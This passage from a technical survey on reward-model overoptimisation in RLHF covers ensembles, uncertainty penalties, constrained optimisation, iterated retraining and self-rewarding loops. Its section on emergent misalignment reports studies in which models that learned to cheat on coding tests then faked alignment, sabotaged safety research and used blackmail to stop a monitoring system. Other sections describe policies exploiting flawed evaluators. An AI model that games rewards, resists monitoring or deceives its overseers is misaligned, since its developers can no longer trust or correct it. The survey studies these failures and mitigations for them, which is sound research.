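| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Every ensemble does much better than the single reward model when the models disagree. But when they share the error, even the most cautious rule leaves the policy worse than it started, and their small disagreement wrongly suggests that the score is reliable. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states this limitation, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

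Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons are likely to share errors. Using different model families and different raters should help, but every model in the ensemble will still learn any preference that all the raters share. The probes described above test for shared errors directly. If every model rewards an empty apology, combining them won't remove the bias.

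An ensemble of three reward models also needs three times the scoring compute of one, plus the memory to hold all three. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) avoids the extra memory by scoring each answer several times with one reward model. It pairs each answer with six different wordings of the grading instructions. For each wording, the final scoring layer runs 12 times with different parts randomly switched off, and the final reward is the average of all the scores. The six wordings multiply the scoring compute by six, but the 12 passes through the small final layer add only about 7% to the time.

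Xue trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO and a very weak KL penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the KL divergence spiked and the gold reward rose and then fell. With PIRA, the KL divergence stayed bounded and the gold reward rose throughout. This result is encouraging, but the policy, the proxy and the gold model all came from the same family and could share weaknesses.

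PIRA gained more accuracy from written grading instructions than from averaging. On one set of comparisons, a Llama reward model ranked 64.3% of pairs correctly. Adding the instructions raised this to 73.0%, and all the averaging together raised it further to 75.5%. Averaging did more for consistency, reducing the standard deviation in Xue's results from 1.6 to 0.7.

### Uncertainty penalties

A single reward model can also estimate where its own scores are unreliable. AdvPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the reward model's internal representation of an answer to estimate how closely the answer resembles those in the training comparisons. The policy then trains against a more pessimistic reward where the resemblance is weak.

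A standard formula for this kind of uncertainty is

u = √( dᵀ M⁻¹ d ), where M = λI + Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Here d is the difference between the representations of the new answer and a reference answer, each dᵢ is the difference between the representations of the two answers in a recorded pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. M measures how much evidence the comparisons provide in each direction. Suppose λ is 1, and the representation has one feature for informativeness and another for apologies. If 99 pairs differ by one unit in informativeness and three others differ by one unit in apologies, the diagonal entries of M are 100 and 4. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for a one-unit change in informativeness and 0.5 for a one-unit change in apologies, so the penalty would be five times as large for a policy that adds a unit of apologies as for one that adds a unit of informativeness.

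This takes less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one reward model and some matrix arithmetic. But it measures only the amount of evidence, so it can't detect when that evidence is wrong. If raters often compared apologetic answers with others and consistently preferred the apologetic ones for a bad reason, the uncertainty would be low and the bias would survive. The method also depends on the reward model's representations, which may be almost identical for two answers that differ in an important way if the model never learned the distinction.

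All uncertainty penalties discourage unfamiliar answers, including unusually good ones. A strong penalty can therefore keep the policy close to what it already does, much as a strong KL penalty would.

### Weight averaging and information limits

Weight averaging averages the parameters of several reward models to produce a single model. The best-known version is WARM, by Ramé and colleagues (2024). Developers still have to train several models, but scoring an answer takes no more compute than with one. Averaging is only likely to work if the models remain close to one another in parameter space, so in practice they need to start from the same pretrained model. Developers therefore can't combine models from different families, and any errors inherited from the shared starting point remain.

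Xue compared PIRA with a version of WARM that averaged checkpoints from the first three passes of one training run. Across six sets of comparisons, this averaging raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the written grading instructions raised its accuracy by another 3.6 to 4.8 points, to within about half a point of PIRA. This is a weak test of weight averaging, because three checkpoints from one run have less opportunity to develop different errors than separately trained models. Accuracy also doesn't establish how well a reward model will withstand optimisation.

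Information-based reward models try to remove irrelevant features before they reach the score. InfoRM is one example. In general, such methods train a compressed representation z to maximise

I(z; preference) − λ · I(z; answer)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours keeping whatever predicts the rater's choice, and the second discourages keeping anything else. A feature with no relation to the choice, such as an arbitrary turn of phrase, should disappear. Length may well remain, because raters do tend to prefer longer answers, so length really does help to predict the label. Compression removes accidental noise but keeps biases that the raters themselves have. Setting λ too high can also remove rare features that matter, such as a subtle safety warning.

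### Constrained optimisation

A developer who knows that a measure stops being useful beyond some point can train the policy to respect a limit instead of always seeking more. Moskovitz and colleagues applied constrained optimisation to overoptimisation in 2023. The usual method attaches an adjustable price λ to breaking the limit. To hold a quantity g at or below c, the policy maximises

E[r] − λ · (E[g] − c)

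and after each step the program raises λ if the limit is broken and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, if there is room to spare.

For instance, suppose the limit on mean answer length is 300 tokens and the current mean is 340. If the program increases λ, the penalty per token, by 0.00001 for each token over the limit, λ rises by 0.0004 per step. After ten such steps, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's reward by 0.4 points. λ keeps rising until padding no longer increases the reward. Unlike with a fixed length penalty, the developer doesn't have to guess the right value, and the adjustment adds almost no computation to training.

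The limit is hard to choose. Developers can put a ceiling on the proxy reward itself at the point where true quality starts to fall, but finding that point requires independent measurements. A ceiling on the mean proxy reward can also allow a bad mixture of answers. In the warranty example, true reward is close to its peak when the mean proxy reward is 0.44. A policy that gives the vague answer 89% of the time and the invented one 11% of the time has the same mean proxy reward, but its mean true reward is −0.22. A ceiling therefore works better together with a KL penalty, which heavily penalises such a mixture.

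Limits on particular features may also leave other exploits available. Once padding no longer raises the score, the policy may find another way to raise it, such as using confident language. The developer can add a constraint for each new exploit, but only after noticing it.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A policy that learns an exploit can also begin to misbehave in other settings. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

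Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail. The policy could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions hinted at both tricks. Jose and Stastny trained the policy with GRPO for 24 steps, ran each condition several times, and used a repaired version of the environment as a control.

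Jose and Stastny then examined the policies in settings unrelated to programming tests. An automated auditor held conversations designed to draw out harmful or deceptive behaviour. In one scenario, the policy could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system for monitoring it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a regulatory violation to expand its role. They averaged the results into one misalignment score. The score rose clearly as policies learned to cheat, but not in runs where the policy never learned to cheat.

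One remedy that worked well was inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to describe the exploit as acceptable. In this case the policy was told that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The policies still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of policies that hadn't. This is probably because a policy that cheats with permission doesn't learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tested.

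Policies trained with and without the extra instructions both learned to pass the tests by cheating, so no one could have told from the training reward that only those trained without the instructions became broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same idea before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour after training.

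It is uncertain how often reward hacking spreads in this way. The experiment used one model and one small environment, and its instructions pointed out the exploits. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Some open models have also learned to cheat across many coding tasks with almost no change in unrelated behaviour. These experiments used test suites as evaluators, so they provide only indirect evidence about policies that exploit a learned reward model.

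Fixing the exploit is still better where possible, because inoculation leaves the cheating in place. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, training on the repaired environment avoided both problems. When a developer finds that a policy has learned an exploit, the next evaluation should also test behaviour well outside the training task.

### Collapse under a correct reward

*Beyond Binary* (2026) seems to support the view that a correct evaluator would make this monitoring unnecessary. In its multi-turn coding experiments, a policy trained on a fixed reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while policies rewarded based on the results of running their code kept improving. The paper attributes the collapse to unfamiliar programs that the reward model scored wrongly, and describes feedback from running code as immune to that problem.

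Such feedback doesn't make training stable, however. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with REINFORCE on programming problems, rewarding a program only when it passed the grader's checks. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the problems and the grader stayed the same. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of self-improving systems, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that the dynamics of optimisation alone can cause such a collapse.

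This differs from overoptimisation as defined here, because the reward and the quality it measures fall together. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the policy around brittle patterns and overwrote its general programming ability. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the main experiments tracked only the pass rate. The 200-step run used a single random seed, though shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall.

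A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Lin trained policies in three consecutive stages of 50 steps, with no penalty, a fixed penalty or a gradually increasing one. All three policies reached a pass rate of 100% in the first stage but finished it at 7% or less. The policy without a penalty finished the second stage at 75% and the third at 22%, while neither of the others finished above 10% in either stage. Lin argues that the penalty made recovery harder by tying each later stage to the damaged policy from the previous one. With so few runs, that effect is less certain than the penalty's failure to prevent collapse.

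Returning to an earlier checkpoint worked better. Another 20 steps of training from the long run's step-50 policy ended with a pass rate of 81%, while 20 steps from its step-150 policy ended at zero. Lin then automated the choice of checkpoint over ten stages of up to 20 steps each. After every stage, the program carried forward the best checkpoint and limited the next stage to three steps more than the previous one had needed to reach its peak. The final pass rate averaged 22.2% over three runs, compared with 11.8% over five runs without the rule. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

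Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO raised the final average to 20.7% without any stopping rule, but the pass rate still fell by about 17 percentage points from its peak within a typical stage. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three runs, but the third collapsed in its last stage and brought the average down to 17.0%. In the REINFORCE runs, the decline typically began around step 17 of 20, so a check at the end of the stage came too late to prevent it. With a correct reward, the pass rate on each training batch is a reliable measure of quality that requires no extra evaluation, so a developer can check it at every step and save checkpoints often enough to recover the policy from its peak.

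## Retraining the reward model between rounds

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but the errors remain. Correcting them takes new comparisons, preferably of the answers the policy has learned to give. In iterated RLHF, developers collect such comparisons after each round and train a new reward model on them before optimising again.

### How a round works

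A round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes at least two answers to each of a batch of prompts.
2. People compare the answers. A program or a separate model can take their place, as long as its judgements come from outside the training loop.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without the older ones.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, which stays fixed until the next round.

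The first reward model learns from the answers of an unoptimised model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, those answers mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable at the high scores that optimisation pushes towards. New comparisons between the current policy's answers fill that gap. If the reward model is also tested on those answers, the chi-squared divergence in the earlier bound on mean error is zero when the next round of training starts, and the bound loosens only as the policy changes.

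In the warranty example, the first reward model overrates an invented answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. Only about 6 in a thousand pairs of answers from that policy contain both the invented answer and the correct one. After training with β = 1, the policy gives the invented answer 27% of the time, and about 208 in a thousand new pairs contain both. If the new reward model learns the true rewards from these pairs, training the reference policy again with the same β gives a mean true reward of 0.53 instead of −0.15.

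Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were early to use this procedure at scale, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their later policies supplied far more high-scoring answers than the original dataset had, which should help a reward model learn to tell a very good answer from a good one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. But their ratings still didn't match the reward models' predictions, so the new comparisons had not removed all the error. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, cite Meta's Llama 2 as another project in which iterated training significantly improved the model.

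Labellers can compare only what the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling may never reach the best answer if the policy rarely gives it. If that answer comes up once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 1,000 pairs has an 18% chance of including it.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how overoptimisation changes from round to round. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better of each pair. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs.

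Each round included 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, so the policy could move far enough to overoptimise. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They ran one of the main configurations with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

Anyone running several rounds has three decisions to make, and Wolf and colleagues tested several options for each:

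- Data: train the reward model on the latest comparisons only, on all of them, or on a sample of constant size drawn equally from every round.
- Reward models: use only the newest, average its scores with those of its predecessors, take the lowest score, or average all their parameters.
- Starting policy: go back to the fine-tuned model that preceded RLHF, continue from the last round's policy, or start from a point between the last round's initial and final parameters.

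The most robust combination was to pool all the comparisons, use only the newest reward model, and restart from the fine-tuned model. With these choices, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over the rounds, and the policy earned more gold reward at a given KL divergence. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Every option still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 reports the same main findings.

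The difference was greatest far from the starting policy. In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL under all three ways of choosing the data, if the policy had restarted from the fine-tuned model.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first and then diverged at high KL, and they did so fastest in the first round. Retraining the reward model therefore delays and weakens the divergence, but with continued optimisation the policy will still reach answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

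### Keeping old comparisons and old reward models

Pooling helped most between about 50 and 200 nats. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round's without using more data, so newer comparisons are more useful than the original ones. Pooling also gives the reward model more data, but makes its training take longer.

Keeping the old comparisons in the training data should also prevent the reward model from forgetting earlier corrections. The corrected policy in the warranty example gives the invented answer only 0.09% of the time, so a thousand pairs of its answers include the invented one about twice. A reward model trained only on those pairs could easily overrate the invented answer again, because they contain almost no evidence against it.

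A thousand comparisons is a very small training set, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Some of the improvement over four rounds may come from fixing an initial shortage of data that a large developer wouldn't have. We also can't tell from these results how a single round with 4,000 labels would have compared with four rounds of 1,000 each.

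Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their parameters did not significantly improve on using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling. Both methods require running every earlier reward model throughout training, so pooling is simpler for a developer who still has the old comparisons.

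### Where the policy should restart

Continuing from the latest policy keeps the previous round's optimisation, which restarting from the fine-tuned model discards, but it also keeps whatever the policy learned from the old reward model's mistakes. If each round penalises KL divergence from its own starting policy, the scores from successive rounds add up, as they do with reference resets, so after two rounds the old reward model's scores count as much as the new one's. In the warranty example with β = 1, continuing gives a mean true reward of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for restarting, because both rounds reward the correct answer. But the policy still invents a warranty term 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.09% after a restart.

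Continuing worked much worse in Wolf and colleagues' experiment than in this calculation. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model improved every round, even though comparisons were sampled in the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy: the policy's answers had become so uniform that they left few alternatives for training to reinforce.

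When training started from intermediate parameters, the average improved from round to round, and a larger reward model helped considerably, but the most severely overoptimised runs did not recover. In Lin's programming experiments, a badly collapsed checkpoint also failed to recover with further training. A developer who wants to carry a policy forward should therefore choose a checkpoint from before its quality peaked, or from the peak at the latest.

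### Reweighting labels during a run

Collecting labels takes time, so Ackermann and colleagues developed a way to retrain the reward model during a run with the comparisons they already had. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) / ( π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x) )

The weighting gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy is. The expected weighted loss on pairs from the reference policy equals the expected unweighted loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

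In the warranty example, each of the 6 pairs that set the invented answer against the correct one would get a weight of about 36. Together they would count for as much as the 208 pairs in a fresh sample. But they are still only six labels, so one wrong label among them would have as much influence as about 36 wrong labels in an unweighted sample. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this problem through a term proportional to W/√n, where W is the largest weight and n is the number of comparisons. If W grows tenfold, keeping that term constant takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

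They tested the method on summarising online posts and on short chat requests, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. After every 100,000 training answers, they retrained the reward model, made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value network. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by the gold model.

| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
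|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains from retraining are large for summaries and modest for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, retraining the reward model twice raised the win rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

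Much of this improvement doesn't seem to come from the reweighting. In a separate test with the 1-billion-parameter summariser, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary PPO and 71.7% with the full method. Updating the KL reference while keeping the original reward model alone raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points were measured with a single random seed, and the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment was 1.7 to 2.9 points.

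The weights used for language models were also nearly equal. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become e^100 times as likely would count at most about 1.1 times as much as one whose probability hadn't changed. Raising the exponent as high as 0.03 produced no clear trend. Retraining might help mainly because the new reward model's random errors differ from the old one's, which would make the method resemble an ensemble spread out over time.

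Importance weighting also needs the reference policy's probability for every answer, so it can't use comparisons collected from unknown models. It adds no information about answers the labellers never saw.

### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues update the reward model at every training step, again without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal activations the policy computes as it processes an answer. They found that these activations are more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. The hidden states could therefore help a reward model track changes in the policy.

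R2M adds an attention layer that combines the policy's last-layer activations with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The reward model relies on its own representation at first and gradually gives the policy's activations more weight. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treating them as the preferred and rejected answers. An extra loss term widens the differences between scores within each group of answers. R2M updates only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, so this adds little computation to training.

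The table compares R2M with alternatives, all using the policy-gradient method RLOO. The chat results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the summarisation results are win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Treatment of the reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra training on labelled pairs before the run | 30.5% | 67.3% |
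| Only the scoring layer updated during the run | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Both parts of the method matter. Adding hidden states without training the reward model to use them seriously harmed performance. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states improved chat but made summaries worse. When random noise replaced the hidden states, the chat result was 25.4%.

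The training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, however, so R2M has no outside source of correction. If the reward model overrates the invented warranty answer, that answer will be preferred in every pair that includes it, and the update will reinforce the mistake. R2M is therefore close to systems whose evaluators learn from the system's own judgements. Some evidence suggests that the updates did more good than harm. On held-out comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the fixed reward model to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. But a test on a standard dataset can miss errors on the unusual answers that a heavily optimised policy gives. Labelling some of those answers would be a better check.

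### When to stop and retrain

Developers can decide when to retrain by testing the reward model on the policy's current answers. Labelling 300 pairs measures accuracy with a standard error of less than 3 percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 72% to 62%. Some of the fall may occur because an optimised policy gives similar answers, which are harder for anyone to rank. To check for this, developers can have two people label each pair. A fall in the reward model's accuracy without a fall in the labellers' agreement suggests a problem with the reward model. Developers can then add the labels to the next training set, but not to the final audit.

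The independent score also helps determine when to end a round. Once it stops rising, more optimisation against the same reward model brings little benefit, and the labelling budget is better spent on a new round. It makes sense to stop earlier if the next round will continue from the current policy, since Wolf and colleagues found damaged policies very hard to recover.

Retraining too often can also be harmful. Ackermann and colleagues got a clearly better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward when they retrained after every 100,000 answers than after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because the value network starts again after each retraining and needs time to become accurate. They recommend training the policy until it converges on the current reward model before retraining the reward model. This is risky when quality peaks well before convergence, and methods without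 a value network may tolerate more frequent retraining.

When each round needs new human labels, cost usually determines how often the reward model is retrained. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes large batches of labels and few policy updates, because each update of a language model is expensive. A project like InstructGPT, which used rankings for 33,000 prompts, would need rankings for about 99,000 to run three rounds of that size. Each round also takes time, because labelling can't start until the policy has finished training, and the next reward model can't be trained until the labelling is done.

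The compute required depends on how much the developer reuses. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 for four rounds with their small models, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. With pooling, the fourth reward model trains on four times as much data as the first, and the four reward models together train on ten batches of comparisons instead of four. This is usually a small expense next to the policy optimisation and the human labels.

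### Whether retraining only moves the flaws

Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that retraining merely replaces one set of exploitable errors with another. Their results mostly suggest otherwise. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, whereas it would have stayed the same if each new reward model had been as exploitable as the last. The collapse at high KL also disappeared.

Repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to settle, though. The ideal end point is a reward model that stays the same when the developer optimises a policy against it and retrains it on that policy's answers. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition. A slight change in scores can change which answer scores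 highest, and a strongly optimised policy will switch to the new one.

A theoretical account of how retraining can fail comes from Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Each answer affects the policy's rewards twice, first through its current score and again through what the next reward model learns from it. For a reward model fitted to numerical ratings, the second effect is roughly proportional to

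−( r̂ − u ) · ‖∇r̂‖²

where r̂ is the current score, u is the labeller's rating, and ‖∇r̂‖² measures how strongly training on the answer changes its score. The term is negative for an overrated answer, because the next reward model will lower its score. A policy that took this into account would avoid such answers, but PPO and REINFORCE ignore it and exploit the error for as long as it lasts.

In the paper's simulations, retraining was most likely to fail when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Such a model can fit the policy's recent answers only by becoming less accurate elsewhere. When the reward model was a small neural network trained on only the latest 50 answers, the policy approached the best action and then drifted away from it. A larger network could substantially improve the result. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' experience that larger reward models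 and pooled data both helped.

Gauthier and colleagues then added the missing term to the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On 817 test questions, a language-model judge preferred this model's answers 440 times and those of ordinary iterated training 256 times, with 121 ties. That version consulted the simulated labeller while choosing which answers to train on, an advantage the ordinary method didn't have. A version that estimated the term from successive reward models won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These tests compare two retraining methods, so they don't establish that ordinary retraining made the policy worse than it was at the start. A drawback of the correction is that it gives a bonus to any answer that labellers rate more highly than the reward model does, including a false answer they find convincing.

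The main gap in the reassuring evidence concerns mistakes by labellers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal labelling mistakes. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when an unwanted bias tended to accompany better answers, retraining curbed the bias only in the later of five rounds, and the policy's quality then improved more slowly.

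More rounds can strengthen an error that the labellers share. If they can't tell that a warranty term in an answer is invented, and they prefer the answer because it sounds definite, each round adds comparisons favouring such answers, and pooling the data across rounds keeps them all.

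## Letting the evaluator change with the policy

Iterated RLHF corrects the reward model with judgements from outside the training loop. Other systems train the evaluator on the policy's answers or on the evaluator's own judgements. One reason is to save the cost of labelling. Another is that people may eventually be unable to judge the answers of models more capable than they are. The risk is a self-confirming loop, in which the evaluator gives high scores to what the policy already does and the policy then does more of it.

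### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced a method in which one model both answers prompts and grades the answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, unchanging model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
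3. The same model graded each answer out of 5 three times, and the program averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the next model on these pairs.

Each new model both generated and graded the answers in the following round, so the evaluator changed whenever the policy did. Over two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly learning to use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off eventually. They also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop each round.

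A newer method, R-Zero, rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on tasks with checkable answers from 44.9 to 49.6. Performance peaked in the second iteration and then declined.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. Putting that reward into the KL-regularised solution gives

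π_next(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( ln π(y | x) / β ) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and renormalises them. In the warranty example, this leads to:

| Policy | Vague | Correct | Invented | Mean self-reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.65 | 0.27 |
| After one round | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | −0.42 | 0.15 |
| After two rounds | 0.97 | 0.03 | almost 0 | −0.13 | 0.03 |

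The score the policy gives itself rises while its true reward falls almost to zero, because the vague answer was the most common at the start. If the correct answer had started with a probability of 0.70, two rounds would have raised it to 0.97. A model that reads and grades its answers can use more information than their log-probabilities, and it can give a higher grade to an answer that it rarely produces. But nothing in the loop corrects an error that the model makes both when answering and when grading.

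### Judging the judge

Yuan and colleagues' later rounds trained the model only to answer better, so any improvement in its grading was a side effect. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own gradings of its answers. The method then trains the model's answering on pairs of answers and its grading on pairs of gradings. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding training with the same correction for length.

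*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that meta-judges can detect flawed reasoning and systematic bias. It adds that earlier work focused on matching human preferences and often ignored the biases in them. When one model writes the answer, grades it and reviews the grade, a preference for confident answers can affect all three steps.

### Training a judge alongside the solver

Chu and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by labelling pairs according to how the answers were produced, without using the judge's scores. Their system, J-Zero, has a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. Each iteration has three stages:

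1. The challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores poorly, with a penalty for repetition.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps on the tasks where its scores vary most.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on new pairs. In some, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer.

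The researchers checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those labels initially trained the judge on the wrong order. That share passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%.

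Over ten iterations, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on checkable tasks and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the model improved at a similar rate for three iterations, then levelled off, reaching 52.7 and 16.4. Updating the judge clearly helped on open-ended tasks, but training with the frozen judge still produced about 70% of the combined gain across both task types. The judge started as a strong public reward model, so the system depended on earlier preference data. Because benchmark scores determined which checkpoint counted as the best, they were not an independent test.

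*Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) would call it recursive self-improvement to use a retrained judge in the next policy update. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that connect the policy and evaluator more closely: SCORE, whose solver and evaluator share parameters, and CURE, which trains a coding model together with a unit-test writer.

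### Rubrics and tests that change

A rubric or test program can also change during optimisation. In EvoRubrics, for example, a rubric generator trains in competition with the policy. Other systems keep all model weights fixed and rewrite only instructions and code.

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an agent and its evaluator separate sets of instructions, skills and working rubrics. The agent attempts a task, the evaluator inspects the result with tools, and an editor proposes changes to either set. To test a change to the evaluator, a fixed reviewer compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same results. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report whichever report it sees first.

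On 600 office-workflow tasks, a single attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time, and choosing the best of six attempts raised this to 31.2%. The full method reached 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator stayed fixed. The standard deviation across three runs was about 2 points, so the benefit of changing the evaluator is uncertain, although the average gain was positive on all three task sets. A search guided by the benchmark's own scores reached 42.6%.

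*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) had models write a test program for each task. The program stays fixed while an agent's workflow evolves, and changes only between rounds. Of 30 file-system tasks, an agent built on GLM-5.2 completed 6 before the workflow search and 18 after it. The tests also accepted three incorrect results, and later revisions fixed all three errors. The system could write useful tests, but it needed the benchmark's own verifier to find these errors. The verifier also decided which test programs were good enough to use and confirmed the reference results used in the corrections.

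### More convincing answers and more lenient judges

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured what can happen without such a check. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. Accuracy, measured by comparing final answers with the hidden solutions, stayed at about 20%.

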